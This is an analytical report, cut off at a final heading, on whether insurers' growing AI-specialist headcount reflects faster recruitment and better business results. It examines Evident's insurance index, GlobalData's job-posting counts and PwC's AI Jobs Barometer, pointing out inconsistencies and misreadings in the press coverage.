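# Insurers' hiring of AI specialists and its link to business results

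## What the June 2026 research reported and what its terms mean

Evident, a London firm, compares how banks and insurers use artificial intelligence (AI). On 16 June 2026 it published the second edition of the Evident AI Index for Insurance, its yearly ranking of 30 large insurers in North America and Europe. Evident (2026) reported that AI-specialist roles at the 30 insurers had grown 32% in a year while their total workforce shrank by 2.2%. An AI specialist is an employee whose job is to build, install or manage AI systems or the data they need, which excludes employees who only use AI in other work, such as a claims clerk who drafts letters with a chatbot.

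Computer Weekly's article on the new edition, *Insurance industry AI recruitment correlates with success*, claims in its headline and opening lines that insurers have sped up their hiring of AI professionals and that such hiring correlates with success.

Evident wrote that AI-specialist roles "grew 32%", which refers to headcount, the number of people in post at a given date. Computer Weekly reported this as insurers having "recruited 32% more" AI experts, which refers to recruitment, the number of people hired over a period. The word "accelerated" is also the magazine's, not Evident's. Evident did use a heading about an escalating "war for talent", but the figures under it count schemes rather than hires. Of the 30 insurers, 25 now advertise AI internships, nine more than a year earlier, and 19 advertise graduate jobs in AI or data science, six more than before.

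"Success" is harder to trace. Computer Weekly supports the claim by reporting that Allianz, first in the ranking, employs 28% more AI specialists than AXA, which came second. Success in that sense means a high place in the index, and AI staff, training and hiring schemes make up 45% of an insurer's score. The closest Evident itself came to the claim in 2026 was a remark by its co-chief executive, Alexandra Mousavizadeh, that strength in AI talent "underpins this performance", which Allianz (2026) printed in its announcement of the result. She, too, was referring to the ranking. CIO Dive, another trade publication, made the claim more strongly, reporting that Evident had found talent was "critical to success".

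A year earlier, Evident had gone further and made a claim about money, which is more interesting than a claim about rank. In *New Evident AI Insurance Index*, the newsletter that launched the first edition, Mousavizadeh and Ayles (2025) wrote that firms that embrace AI had lowered their expense ratio, a measure of running costs.

The coverage also differs from Evident's summary on the gap between the two leaders and the other insurers. Evident describes it as narrowing, but Sellers (2026), in *Allianz leads the pack*, wrote of the same research that it was beginning to "calcify".

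### Evident and the 30 insurers

Mousavizadeh and Annabel Ayles founded Evident after working together at Tortoise Media, a news company. Mousavizadeh designed an index there that compared countries' strength in AI, according to Evident's *About us*. Evident began with banks, and Kahn (2023) reported on its first index in January 2023 in *JPMorgan Chase tops first-of-its-kind ranking of A.I. progress in banking*. An index of insurers followed in June 2025.

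Evident earns money from benchmarking packages and memberships. It lists among its members AI strategy teams and communications leaders at banks and insurers, and consultants who advise them. It also offers companies a service that explains their position in the index and where they could improve. The companies it ranks are therefore also potential customers. This gives Evident a reason to present AI capability as worth paying for, although it does not make the figures wrong. A communications team will also naturally publicise a good result.

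Evident's staff and software gather public data about each insurer and score the insurer on talent, innovation, leadership and transparency. Evident calls this method "outside-in" and the combined result "AI maturity".

Evident chose the 30 by looking for the insurers that collect the most premiums and hold the most assets. Insurance Journal's *Ranking* (2026) lists nine property and casualty insurers, nine composite insurers and ten life insurers, which leaves two reinsurers, Munich Re and Swiss Re. Property and casualty insurers, such as Liberty Mutual and Progressive, cover cars, homes, businesses and legal liability. Life insurers pay out on death, and many also sell pensions and other savings products. Composite insurers, such as Allianz and AXA, sell both life insurance and property and casualty insurance. Reinsurers take on part of the risk that other insurers have accepted. These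 categories are a little imprecise. For example, Evident treats the Canadian company Manulife as a life insurer, while Sellers calls it a composite.

AI is more useful to some types of insurer than to others. According to Risk & Insurance's *AXA, Allianz Dominate AI Maturity Rankings as Industry Transformation Accelerates* (2025), property and casualty insurers sell short-term policies, deal with customers often and collect plenty of structured data, all of which helps in training AI models. Life insurers may hold a policy for decades and rarely hear from the customer. In the first edition, property and casualty insurers averaged 37.7 points for AI maturity and life insurers averaged 29.2, so differences in score across all 30 insurers partly reflect the type of insurance they sell.

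### How an insurer makes money

An insurer collects premiums first and pays claims later. It makes an underwriting profit if premiums exceed claims and business costs, and it earns a return by investing the money it holds in the meantime. Allianz, for example, manages about 769 billion euros for its insurance customers.

Three ratios describe underwriting results. If an insurer earns $100 in premiums and its claims, including the cost of handling them, come to $65, its loss ratio is 65%. Selling and running the policies costs another $28, so its expense ratio is 28%. The two add up to a combined ratio of 93%, which leaves $7 in underwriting profit. An insurer with a combined ratio above 100% loses money on underwriting and needs investment income to make up the difference.

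Claims are the larger cost. Sellers gives the usual range as 60% to 80% of premium income. (CIO Dive mistakenly described this cost as revenue, writing that the business earns up to 80% of its income from claims processing.) If AI helped the insurer in the example cut its claims costs by a tenth, by choosing risks better or catching more fraud, the combined ratio would fall by 6.5 points. Cutting expenses by a tenth would lower it by only 2.8 points.

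The loss ratio includes the cost of handling claims, so a tool that lets claims staff work faster lowers the loss ratio but not the expense ratio. The effect of a few hundred engineers on the loss ratio is hard to detect, because one bad storm season can outweigh it. The combined ratio is of little use for life insurers, whose obligations run for decades and depend heavily on investment returns, so analysts judge them by other measures.

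### Underwriting and claims handling

Underwriting is deciding whether to insure a risk, at what price and on what terms. For a commercial policy, it starts with documents from a broker. Someone extracts the facts, discards unsuitable applications and passes the rest to the right underwriter, who assesses the risk and sets a price.

Evident's *Insurers embrace AI, but are not yet giving it the final say* (2026) covers 37 uses of AI that the 30 insurers announced in the second quarter of 2026. Underwriting and pricing was the fastest-growing area, but the new tools were mostly for the early steps of taking in and sorting applications. Few insurers gave AI agents, meaning systems that carry out several steps on their own, real autonomy over prices, coverage or claims decisions.

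Some tools bear more directly on the underwriter's judgement. AXA XL, AXA's property and casualty subsidiary, worked with the satellite company Kayrros on a model that combines 20 variables, including terrain, dryness and the routes of power lines, into a wildfire risk score. Mousavizadeh and Ayles say the model gives underwriters a better view of potential losses and gives clients live maps showing where to clear brush or move stock.

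Claims handling begins when a customer reports a loss. The insurer checks that the policy covers it, estimates the damage, looks for signs of fraud and pays or refuses. Claims management accounts for 28% of the AI uses that the 30 insurers have disclosed, according to Sellers, compared with 17% for underwriting and pricing. In one of the older examples, Progressive's customers upload photographs of a damaged car, and a computer-vision model identifies the type and location of the damage and estimates the repair cost. Progressive says its adjusters now complete two and a half times as many claims with the model, a figure that Mousavizadeh and Ayles repeat.

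Allianz's Nemo, launched in November 2025, covers more of the process. It handles claims for spoiled food. *Allianz claims top spot as gap between insurers opens up* (Sellers, 2026) describes seven agents that take a claim from the customer's photograph to settlement. Separate agents check storm data, confirm that the policy covers the loss, assess fraud risk, make the payment and keep a log for regulators. A human reviewer still authorises the payout. *New Evident AI Index for Insurance* (Mousavizadeh and Ayles, 2026) reported that processing time for some of these claims fell from days to hours.

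### The main AI jobs

Tools like these need several kinds of specialist. AI development means designing, training and adapting models. AI software implementation means fitting a model into a company's existing systems. Data engineering supplies both with data through pipelines that collect, clean and move it, and AI product management takes a tool from development into daily use. For a wildfire score, a product manager would first find out whether underwriters wanted one. A data engineer would keep the satellite feed running, a developer would train the model on it, and an implementation engineer would put the score on the underwriter's screen.

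The mix of AI roles varies by type of insurer. Evident found that composite insurers and reinsurers drove most of the growth in AI development roles, which it attributed to their need for complex risk models across many countries and lines of business. Property and casualty insurers and life insurers had more depth in software implementation, aiming for quicker improvements in everyday operations. In the 2025 edition, only Allianz and AXA had more product managers than Liberty Mutual. Participants at a roundtable that Evident (2026) held in July, with speakers from Allianz UK, Munich Re and Liberty Mutual, said insurers lack "business translators" who understand both the technology and the insurance.

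Evident interprets the growth in development and implementation roles as a shift away from building data pipelines on a large scale. CIO Dive reported that data engineering roles are shrinking. These roles could become a smaller share of a growing total without falling in number, so the two descriptions may not mean the same thing.

Deciding which jobs to include is a serious problem for anyone counting AI workers. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) separated people who build AI from people who use it at work and people whose tasks it may change. They trained a classifier to read the duties in American job advertisements as well as the job titles. It marked 94% of advertisements for machine learning engineers as AI development, but only 52% of those for data scientists.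 By their definition, the United States had about 519,000 AI development workers in March 2026, compared with nearly 28 million by the centre's earlier definition, which used occupation alone.

Counting everyone with AI training as part of an insurer's AI workforce would include almost all of Allianz's staff. The company employs about 156,000 people, and its generative AI course reached more than 150,000 employees, according to Insurance Journal's account of Evident's findings.

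### Why different measures give different answers

Even with an agreed definition, AI headcount can grow without any increase in recruitment. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 AI specialists, and each year it hires 300 and loses 100. After two years it has 1,400, a rise of 40%, although it hired no faster in the second year than in the first. The insurer could also add 200 AI specialists without hiring anyone, by retraining analysts and giving them new titles.

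A job posting advertises a vacancy, which may not lead to a hire. Companies withdraw vacancies, fail to fill them, or advertise to replace people who have left. Openings can therefore rise sharply without a similar rise in hiring or employment. In the United States, openings in finance and insurance more than doubled in a year while hiring barely changed, and insurance payrolls fell again in October (Sellers, 2026, *Insurance job openings surge to 443,000 even as insurers keep cutting staff*). Researchers still sometimes use postings to estimate employment. Rathinam and Kinoshita assumed that the share of AI work in an occupation's postings matches its share among people already in that occupation, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly for AI roles.

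Surveys of employers record plans and opinions, which may change before anyone is hired. The source of a survey also matters. CIO Dive cites one from Simplifai, which sells AI agents, in which more than four in five insurers said they spend at least $5 million a year on AI. That money could go to software licences or consultants rather than staff.

Company accounts have firmer totals for premiums, claims and costs, but those totals combine the effect of AI with the effects of weather, prices and other events that year. When an insurer publishes a separate figure for what AI has earned or saved, it is normally management's own estimate. Economists try to isolate AI's effect by following many companies over several years and comparing those that hired more AI staff with similar ones that hired fewer. They have to account for the possibility that prosperous companies hire more specialists because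 they have more money to spend. Their data are also usually some years old when published, and come mostly from companies that do not sell insurance.

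## Counts of AI staff at 30 large insurers

Evident counts insurers' AI staff without access to company payrolls, using what the insurers publish and what employees write about themselves online. It decides which job titles to include, and the 32% growth figure depends on those choices.

### How Evident counts

According to a passage from Evident's 2026 report quoted in Insurance Journal, Evident uses large language models and its own machine-learning tools to extract data from company reports, press releases, investor material, websites, social media accounts and interviews with executives. It adds data from "a range of third-party data platforms", which the passage does not name. Kahn (2025), in *Insurance companies are embracing AI. But they aren't talking much about ROI*, listed LinkedIn profiles, patent filings and news articles among the sources for the first edition.

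Most of the staff count probably comes from LinkedIn or something like it. Companies may announce a training scheme or a new chief AI officer in a press release, but a company with tens of thousands of employees will seldom say there how many machine learning engineers it has. Carrier Management, the trade magazine whose analysis Insurance Journal carried, emailed Evident to ask what data it had used to count AI and data staff and sort them into roles, but Evident did not reply. Evident's paying members can explore the data behind the ranking on a dashboard, according to Mousavizadeh and Ayles (2025) in *Special Edition*, so an insurer that buys a membership is better placed to check the count than an outside researcher.

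Evident has explained how it counts AI staff more fully for banks than for insurers. In a report on AI talent in banking, Evident (2023) sorted more than 240 job titles into six groups. It called three of them the "AI & Data Core". These were AI development (which includes data scientists and machine learning engineers), data engineering, and governance and ethics. The other three were model risk, quantitative analysis, and implementation, which ranges from software developers to AI product managers. The core came to 46,000 people at 60 banks and payment companies. Including the other three groups could bring the total to as many as 100,000, roughly double the core.

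Implementation is the hardest group to count, because most software developers at a bank do not work on AI. Evident included people with these titles only if their online profile mentioned a term such as "AI" or "ML". This filter is sensible, but it adds developers who put "AI" on their profile without changing jobs and misses those who build AI tools but never mention it. Evident may use the same filter for insurers. If so, some of the 32% could come from people describing their work differently, since implementation is one of the two groups in which Evident reported growth.

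Evident also acknowledged that banks use the same title for very different jobs. Some data scientists build complex models, while others do simpler analysis, often in Excel. An outside count can miss people whom the company regards as AI staff. JPMorgan Chase had told investors that it employed 600 machine learning engineers, but Evident found only some employees with that exact title, and many people with software engineering titles seemed to be doing the same work.

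Use of online job platforms also varies by country, and Evident advised caution when comparing countries. This applies to insurers too. In the 2025 edition, AI staff made up 2.09% of employees at American insurers and 1.85% across the whole index, a gap small enough that differences in LinkedIn use might explain it.

Still, the 32% growth rate could be close to correct even if the counts of AI staff are far off, provided that Evident counted the same way in both years and its errors stayed about the same.

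### What the two editions found

In June 2025 Evident identified more than 23,000 AI staff at the 30 insurers, or 1.85% of their employees, according to Risk & Insurance. Ten insurers employed 59% of them, an average of about 1,360 each, compared with about 470 at each of the other 20.

A year later, Evident reported the 32% growth and said that AI specialists were "almost one in 50 employees". Its headline findings did not include a new total.

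Allianz and AXA together employ 20% of the AI development staff in the index, according to Insurance Edge's *Insurers continue to invest in AI says Evident AI Index* (2026). The two companies therefore have a large influence on Evident's finding that composite insurers and reinsurers drove the growth in AI development roles.

Eleven of the 30 insurers now have a chief AI officer or equivalent, and two-thirds of these executives have held the post for less than a year. About seven have therefore been appointed since mid-2025, although some may have replaced a predecessor.

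Of Evident's findings, the figures on internships and graduate jobs come closest to measuring recruitment. But they count companies rather than openings, so an insurer looking for one intern adds as much to the total as an insurer looking for 50.

Evident reports in its summary that 26 of the 30 insurers already have AI training programmes and that insurers are now "turning their attention toward external talent pipelines". CIO Dive went further, interpreting the report to mean that insurers favoured external hiring over internal development programmes. More insurers are looking for junior AI staff than a year ago, which fits with faster recruitment, but the number they hired is unknown.

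### Headcount growth and recruitment

Some growth in AI headcount comes from existing staff rather than new hires. In its 2023 bank report, Evident wrote that the growing share of AI staff included "existing talent retraining and re-classifying themselves as AI-related talent".

Companies can also gain AI staff by acquiring another business. Capital One's AI team grew 73% in a year, largely because the bank acquired Discover (Mousavizadeh and Ayles, 2025, *Here's the 2025 Evident AI Index*).

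Headcount growth can differ widely from recruitment, as the 2023 bank figures show. The number of core AI staff rose by 4% between October 2022 and March 2023, but 40% of AI staff had started their current role in the roughly 15 months since January 2022. If those starts were spread evenly, about 13% of staff began their role in the five months from October to March. Some replaced people who had left, and others had moved from elsewhere in the same bank.

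Insurers whose AI headcount grew by 32% may have hired far more people than they added to that headcount if many specialists left, or far fewer if they retrained existing employees.

Computer Weekly, which presented the 32% as recruitment, did the same with a figure for banks. Evident (2025) found that one in 50 bank employees works in an AI or data role, but the magazine wrote of one in 50 employees "recruited by the top 10 banks". The trade publication Banking Dive described growth in AI roles at banks as growth in "AI hiring". Confusing staff counts with hiring is common, and Evident's own talk of a "war for talent" probably encourages it.

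### An inconsistency between the editions

The figures for 2025 and 2026 do not fit together. AI staff were 1.85% of the workforce in 2025. If their number then grew by 32% while the workforce shrank by 2.2%, their share in 2026 should have been:

1.85% × 1.32 ÷ 0.978 = 2.5%

That is one employee in 40, but Evident reported almost one in 50 (slightly under 2%), a gap too large for rounding to explain. Working backwards from a share of 2% in 2026 gives about 1.5% in 2025, a fifth lower than the figure Evident published at the time. The two published shares and the 2.2% fall in the workforce alone would imply that the number of AI staff grew by about 6%.

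The same 30 insurers appear in both the 2025 and 2026 editions, so a change in the list is not the cause. Evident's index page gives each insurer's 2026 rank and how many places it has moved since 2025, and the 2025 ranks calculated from those movements fill every place from 1 to 30. Evident therefore seems to have changed how it counts AI staff, how it counts total staff, or how it calculates the share.

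Evident may have narrowed its definition of AI staff. The index page lists two groups, development and implementation, under AI capability and leaves out data engineering. Turner's *Top Banks Advancing AI 2.3x Faster Than the Rest* lists data engineering as one of five groups in Evident's 2025 count for banks. If Evident dropped data engineers from the insurers' count and recalculated the 2025 figure to match, that would explain both the lower share and the 32% growth. The 32% would then exclude a group that CIO Dive described as shrinking, and growth across all AI and data staff would be lower. This is uncertain because the page describes how Evident scores insurers, which may differ from how it counts their staff.

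The two figures could also differ because they were calculated differently, even if both count the same people as AI staff. The 1.85% could be an average of the 30 insurers' percentages, which gives a small insurer as much weight as Allianz, while "one in 50" could be the AI share of all their employees combined. A mid-sized company with an unusually large share of AI staff, such as USAA with nearly one in 20, would raise the first figure much more than the second.

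The workforce totals could also differ. Berkshire Hathaway, one of the 30, owns a railway and many other businesses outside insurance. Counting their employees in only one of the two editions would change the share considerably.

Evident has changed its methods before. It assessed insurers on 76 indicators in 2025 and 68 in 2026. Its first bank index, in January 2023, used the LinkedIn pages of 120,000 employees with any of 39 job titles, according to *AI & Banking Progress Report*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. By June 2023, Evident was using more than 240 titles.

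Evident's totals for banks have also changed. In early 2023, Evident counted 46,000 core AI staff at 60 companies, but a later Evident series, reported by Banking Dive, starts with just over 60,000 at 50 banks in September 2023. Banks are very unlikely to have expanded their AI teams by a third in six months, so the later series almost certainly covers more kinds of job.

Evident does not explain the discrepancy for insurers in its summary of findings or on its methodology page. The 32% may well be a fair comparison of two years counted the same way, but it is unsafe to apply it to the 23,000 figure published in 2025.

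### AI roles added and other jobs lost

Percentages make the growth in AI roles look larger than the fall in the workforce. In numbers of people, it is much smaller.

If 23,000 AI staff were 1.85% of employees, the 30 insurers employed about 1.24 million people in 2025. A 2.2% fall is about 27,000 jobs.

Insurers added roughly 6,000 to 7,400 AI roles, with the exact number uncertain because the editions are inconsistent. Growth of 32% from 23,000 would add about 7,400. Alternatively, 2% of the remaining 1.22 million employees is about 24,300 AI staff, which would be about 5,900 more than a year earlier if the growth rate is right. The net fall of 27,000 jobs already includes the added AI roles, so other jobs must have fallen by about 33,000 to 35,000.

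These estimates assume that the 1.85% is a share of the combined workforce. If it is an average of company percentages, the workforce could be larger. For example, if AI staff grew from 23,000 to about 30,400 and now make up 2% of employees, the insurers employ about 1.5 million people and lost about 34,000 jobs overall. On any of these assumptions, new AI roles made up for only about a fifth of the other jobs lost.

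Evident's figures do not show that AI eliminated the other jobs. An insurer's workforce also shrinks when it sells a subsidiary, moves work to a contractor or leaves vacancies unfilled, and the figures do not separate these causes.

### Whether growth accelerated

Evident has published only one growth rate for insurers' AI staff, and showing that growth has accelerated requires rates for two successive periods. Neither the newsletter that launched the 2025 edition nor Risk & Insurance's detailed summary of the report included a growth rate for AI staff. Growth of 32% would be a marked acceleration if AI headcount grew by 20% in the year to mid-2025, but a slowdown if it grew by 40%.

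Insurers are probably adding more AI staff each year, after subtracting departures. Whatever the starting total, a year of 32% growth adds more people than the year before unless growth in that earlier year was above 47%. That is unlikely, since AI headcount at banks grew by only about 25% in its fastest year on record. But steady growth of 32% would also add more people each year, because the same percentage applies to a larger total.

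Evident has a longer series for banks, and it does show growth accelerating. The banks it covers had just over 60,000 AI staff in September 2023 (Banking Dive), about 70,000 a year later and about 90,000 in October 2025 (both from Mousavizadeh and Ayles). Growth was therefore between 15% and 20% in the first year, and Turner gives 24.8% for the second. Some of the second year's growth came from Capital One's acquisition of Discover, which brought in staff who already worked in AI elsewhere.

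The acceleration at banks may not have lasted through the second year. Evident reported in April 2025 that banks' AI headcount had grown 12.6% in six months, the fastest rate in two years. If growth over the full year was 24.8%, growth in the other six months was about 11%, slightly slower even though Evident had previously noted that more bank staff tend to start new jobs mid-year.

| | Insurers, 2025 edition | Insurers, 2026 edition | Banks, 2025 edition |
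|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| AI staff | Over 23,000 | About 24,000 to 30,000 (calculated) | About 90,000 |
| Growth in AI staff in a year | Not given | 32% | 24.8% |
| Change in total workforce | Not given | −2.2% | +5.3% |
| AI staff as a share of all staff | 1.85% | Almost 2% | About 2% (April 2025) |

AI staff grew faster at the insurers (32%) than at the banks (24.8%), but the rates are only loosely comparable because they cover different years and perhaps different jobs. Insurers also started with fewer AI staff, about 770 per company in 2025 compared with about 1,800 at the banks. Total employment fell at the insurers but grew at the banks, so the combination of more AI specialists and fewer employees overall is not a general pattern across finance.

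AI staff are concentrated in a few companies in both insurance and banking. Ten insurers employ 59% of the insurers' AI staff, and ten banks employ 49% of the AI staff in the bank index. Ten is a third of the insurers but only a fifth of the banks, so AI staff are, if anything, more concentrated at the banks.

Evident's bank ranking is in its fifth edition, which *JPMorganChase still tops AI ranking as big-bank lead widens* (Crosman, 2026) covered in October, but its insurance ranking has had only two. Evident's data cannot show whether AI headcount at insurers is growing faster than before until it publishes a third edition or an earlier count made by the same method.

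## What job advertisements show

Job postings for AI roles in insurance rose by about half in 2025, according to GlobalData, a data and analytics company. GlobalData's counts go back further than Evident's two editions, so they are better for judging whether insurers' demand for AI staff has sped up. They show a deep slump in 2023 and later a strong recovery. It is less clear how many of the postings are for AI specialists, because companies that count postings tend to define AI jobs broadly.

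### How companies count AI postings

GlobalData tracks job postings from thousands of companies every day and analyses them with machine learning, according to Life Insurance International, a trade publication that carries GlobalData's research. The company's method for grouping postings by theme is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how it decides which ones are "related to artificial intelligence".

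Lightcast, which supplies the postings data for the consultancy PwC, classes a posting as an AI job if the text mentions at least one AI-related skill, according to Our World in Data. These skills include machine learning, computer vision, generative AI and AI ethics. A posting for an engineer who trains fraud models and one for a claims clerk who should know how to use generative AI could therefore each count as one AI job.

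For *Insurance is hiring for AI*, Shift Technology reviewed 100 postings from the career pages of leading American insurers by hand. AI appeared in 13 of the 18 postings for technical roles, such as data science, software and product jobs, and in 5 of the 82 for operating roles, such as claims handling and underwriting. Counting every posting that mentions AI would give 18 AI jobs, the same as the number of technical roles, but the count would include five operating jobs and miss five technical ones.

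Of the five operating jobs that mentioned AI, two were among three postings in claims transformation, leadership and product. The other three were among 79 postings for claims handlers, underwriters and investigators. Shift noticed that some entry-level claims postings asked for willingness to use AI or be trained on it, rather than the ability to build it.

The sample is small. Even if Shift had picked the postings at random, 13 out of 18 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 47% to 90%, and 5 out of 82 with a share from 2% to 14%. Shift warns against treating the sample as a census. It also sells AI to insurers and uses the result to argue that they should rewrite claims and underwriting jobs around AI. The study does not support Shift's statement that the evidence of AI hiring is "growing", because one batch of postings cannot show a trend.

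The number of jobs counted as AI-related depends as much on the list of skills as on the rule. Allianz keeps a catalogue of about 200 skills that it considers AI-related. The ten most common in its own postings include data reporting, SQL databases and Microsoft Power BI, a program for making charts and dashboards, all of which analysts were using long before ChatGPT. Lightcast's list may be narrower, but its limits are also a matter of judgement. The OECD study *Measuring the demand for AI skills in the United Kingdom* used a classification rule that went beyond keywords, and found that AI-related jobs averaged only 0.6% of hiring across the British economy between 2017 and 2022. It also found that demand was rising in finance and insurance.

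Duplicates are another source of error. An insurer may advertise one vacancy on its own site and two job boards, or list a remote job separately in five cities. Software can remove identical copies, but a recruitment agency's reworded version is harder to spot. Advertisements can also understate hiring, because companies sometimes use one posting to hire several people.

Counts of job advertisements include vacancies that are never filled, because a data company can see when a posting disappears but not whether the insurer hired anyone.

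Duplicates and unfilled vacancies may be roughly stable from year to year, so they matter less for growth rates. But ordinary postings probably use AI terms more often than in 2022, because far more office jobs now involve AI tools. Growth in AI postings therefore probably overstates growth in demand for specialists, though nobody has measured by how much for insurers.

### GlobalData's counts for insurance

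GlobalData counted 63,293 "active jobs" related to AI expertise in insurance in 2025, Life Insurance International reported. This was the highest total for any year and 50.9% more than in 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about 41,900. In *Insurance is all in on AI, but the foundations are shaky*, Libatique (2026) presented the figure under a line about "record hiring", which confuses active jobs with hires. Computer Weekly made the same kind of mistake with headcount.

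The totals are surprisingly large compared with GlobalData's monthly figures. The whole insurance sector had 2,214 active AI postings in January 2024, according to its *Global artificial intelligence related job trends in the insurance sector*. Insurers added 584 postings that month and took down 804. To reach 41,900 different postings in 2024, they would have needed to add an average of about 3,500 a month, six times as many as they added in January.

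More likely, GlobalData adds up the active postings in each month, so a posting that stays open from March to June would count four times. The total of 41,900 would then mean an average of about 3,500 active postings in 2024, and 63,293 would mean about 5,300 in 2025. Both averages are plausible given 2,214 in January 2024 and a recovery after that. This is an inference, because GlobalData does not describe its annual total this way. It may instead have widened its definition or added companies since early 2024.

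A sum of monthly counts of open postings rises when postings stay open longer. Between October 2023 and January 2024, insurers had 2,429 AI postings open on average and closed 721 a month, so a typical posting stayed up for about three and a half months. If the same jobs took five months to fill, the annual total would rise by more than 40% with no extra vacancies. Some of the 50.9% increase could therefore reflect difficulty in filling jobs.

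GlobalData's earlier figures count only new postings, which avoids this problem. They fell throughout 2023:

| Quarter | New AI postings (calculated) | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2023 | About 3,200 | −28% |
| July to September 2023 | About 2,000 | −52% |
| October to December 2023 | About 1,900 | −61% |

The percentages come from three quarterly articles in Life Insurance International. The total numbers of postings are estimates, made by dividing the top five companies' postings by their combined share of the total. In the last quarter of 2023, for example, those five companies posted 438 AI jobs, which Life Insurance International gave as 23% of the total.

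New AI postings had therefore fallen from roughly 5,000 in the last quarter of 2022 to 1,900 a year later. After that 61% fall, postings would have to grow by 156% to return to their earlier level. They made at least some recovery in 2024 and grew by 50.9% in 2025, but GlobalData's published summaries do not include the 2024 growth rate for AI postings. The nearest figure is from Life Insurance International, which reported that new postings in insurtech, a broader category of insurance technology, were 30% higher in the second quarter of 2024 than a year earlier.

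GlobalData calls 2025 a record year, but the margin may have been small. If each posting stayed open for three and a half months and was counted once a month, the 2025 total represents about 18,000 separate postings. The quarterly figures imply roughly the same number for 2022. The comparison relies on several rough estimates and could easily be off by a few thousand postings in either direction, but it suggests that insurers advertised for AI skills about as heavily in 2025 as in 2022.

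Postings fell sharply in 2023 and grew strongly in 2025. Growth therefore accelerated, but only in a weaker sense than most readers would expect, since they would take "accelerating recruitment" to mean an increase that builds on earlier increases.

GlobalData also covers different companies from Evident, whose index has no category for health insurers. Three health insurers, UnitedHealth, Cigna and Cambia, were among GlobalData's top five advertisers of AI jobs in early 2023. By the end of that year AXA and Allianz, which also lead Evident's ranking, had the most new postings, with 114 and 104, although companies of their size would advertise more jobs of most kinds.

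Fewer than half of new AI postings were for technical jobs. In the last quarter of 2023, computer and mathematical occupations made up 41% of them, management 16%, and business and financial operations 7%.

### PwC's figures for financial services

PwC's yearly AI Jobs Barometer uses far more data but does not separate insurance from banking. PwC's *Two futures for jobs in an AI era* (2026) draws on more than a billion postings from 27 countries, about 449 million of them American. It reports that postings for AI specialists rose by 68.9% between 2024 and 2025, while all postings rose by 8.6%. These growth rates cover only the countries with data back to 2012, rather than all 27. Elsewhere in the report, PwC puts the number of such countries at six.

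PwC defines AI specialist jobs as those that need "advanced AI skills such as prompt engineering or machine learning". In practice it applies Lightcast's rule, under which a job needs only one AI-related skill to count. Many of these jobs would not qualify under Evident's definition, or any other that excludes people who only use AI.

PwC found that AI postings in financial services grew by 77.4% in 2025, while all postings in the sector grew by 12.8%. The AI share of postings rose from 3.4% to 5.4%, which is consistent with those growth rates.

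The report is less consistent about the total number of postings. When discussing pay, PwC refers to "declining overall job postings" in financial services, but its own figure for 2025 shows an increase. The sector's share of postings across the economy did decline, from about 8.4% in 2012 to 4.6% in 2023, before recovering slightly to 5.0% in 2025. Banks and insurers advertised more jobs in 2025 than in 2024, both in AI and overall.

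PwC's figures show the same slump as GlobalData's. AI postings in financial services fell by 39.7% in 2023, more than the 32.8% fall in all postings. PwC says growth then recovered and accelerated further between 2024 and 2025. Unless postings fell again in 2024, the 77.4% rise put them at least 7% above their 2022 level. These figures are better evidence of acceleration than any available for insurance alone, but banks may account for much of the growth.

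Britain's recovery was weaker. AI postings across all sectors there rose by 61%, or 68,000, which only brought them back to around the 2022 level, according to PwC's *UK AI hiring and wages surge as they outpace jobs market* (2026).

PwC also divides AI jobs in financial services into developers and users, who apply AI or need basic knowledge of it. Users made up 88% of AI postings in 2025. Developers made up the other 12%, or about 0.65% of all postings in the sector. PwC does not give separate growth rates for the two groups, so the 77.4% rise could have come mostly from ordinary jobs that now mention AI.

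### Pay for AI skills

Employers competing for scarce specialists should offer higher pay, so advertised pay is another way to check demand. PwC found that AI jobs in financial services paid 53% more than other jobs in the sector in 2025. The premium was 50% for AI users and 78% for AI developers.

PwC calculates these premiums by comparing the average advertised salary of all AI postings in a sector with that of all other postings in that sector, without adjusting for education, experience or location. The calculation does not match people in the same occupation, although PwC illustrates the premium with two lawyers, only one of whom has AI skills. For an insurer, it would compare a machine learning engineer in New York with a call-centre worker in a small town, so much of the gap would exist even without a shortage of AI skills.

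The premium can also change quickly when the mix of postings changes. In Britain it rose from 11% to 34.2% in one year. PwC said in its press release that wages for workers with AI skills had tripled, but only the premium had.

The pay premium for AI skills was 53% in financial services, compared with an average of 62% across sectors. A premium depends partly on what other workers earn. It was highest, at 118%, in consumer markets, where many ordinary jobs are poorly paid. Finance pays relatively well in general, which leaves less room for a large percentage gap. The 53% figure is therefore weak evidence of whether insurers pay enough to attract specialists, although Sellers (2026), in *AI is splitting insurance into two workforces*, took it as a sign that the sector, including insurers, had been slow to reward AI skills.

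### The 163% productivity figure

One finding in the same PwC report seems to connect AI with business results. Among the companies most exposed to AI, the top fifth increased their productivity by 163% on average between 2018 and 2025, compared with 33.5% for the whole group. PwC calls this a "superstar" effect.

PwC gave each company the exposure score of its industry, based on how much of the industry's work involves tasks relevant to AI. Every insurer in the same industry category gets the same score, regardless of how many AI specialists it employs. Because the calculation does not include AI hiring, the finding does not test whether companies that hire more AI staff do better.

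PwC then ranked the companies in the most exposed quarter by productivity growth and took the top fifth. Selecting companies this way almost guarantees a high growth figure and would also produce "superstars" among restaurants or mining companies. A useful comparison would be the top fifth of the least exposed companies, but PwC gives no figure for them.

Productivity here means turnover per employee, which is a poor measure for insurers. If an insurer raises premiums by 20% because car repairs have become more expensive, and keeps the same number of customers and employees, its turnover per employee also rises by 20%. Its staff are doing the same work, and its profits may not have changed. Outsourcing a call centre would also raise the figure.

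The companies in the sample are not typical either. PwC started with about 144,500 companies with at least $50 million in revenue each and ended with about 52,300, mostly because the others lacked the necessary data or belonged to industries without an exposure score. The sample also leaves out companies that closed during the period, which PwC acknowledges creates survivorship bias.

Comparing the most and least exposed companies is more meaningful, since PwC did not choose those groups by their results. Turnover per employee grew by 33.5% in the most exposed quarter and 24.0% in the least exposed. But industries differ in many ways besides exposure to AI, including how much their prices rose. Financial services is the most exposed of the eight sectors PwC compares, yet its productivity grew by only 23%, about the same as the least exposed quarter of companies. PwC may have averaged the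 sector figures differently, so the two are not exactly comparable, but they give little reason to think that exposure to AI was decisive in finance.

Sellers wrote that the superstars differed from other companies by using AI to pursue growth rather than to cut jobs. PwC recommends this strategy to business leaders, but its calculation includes no information about whether or how any of the companies used AI.

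### The reported 70% rise in Britain

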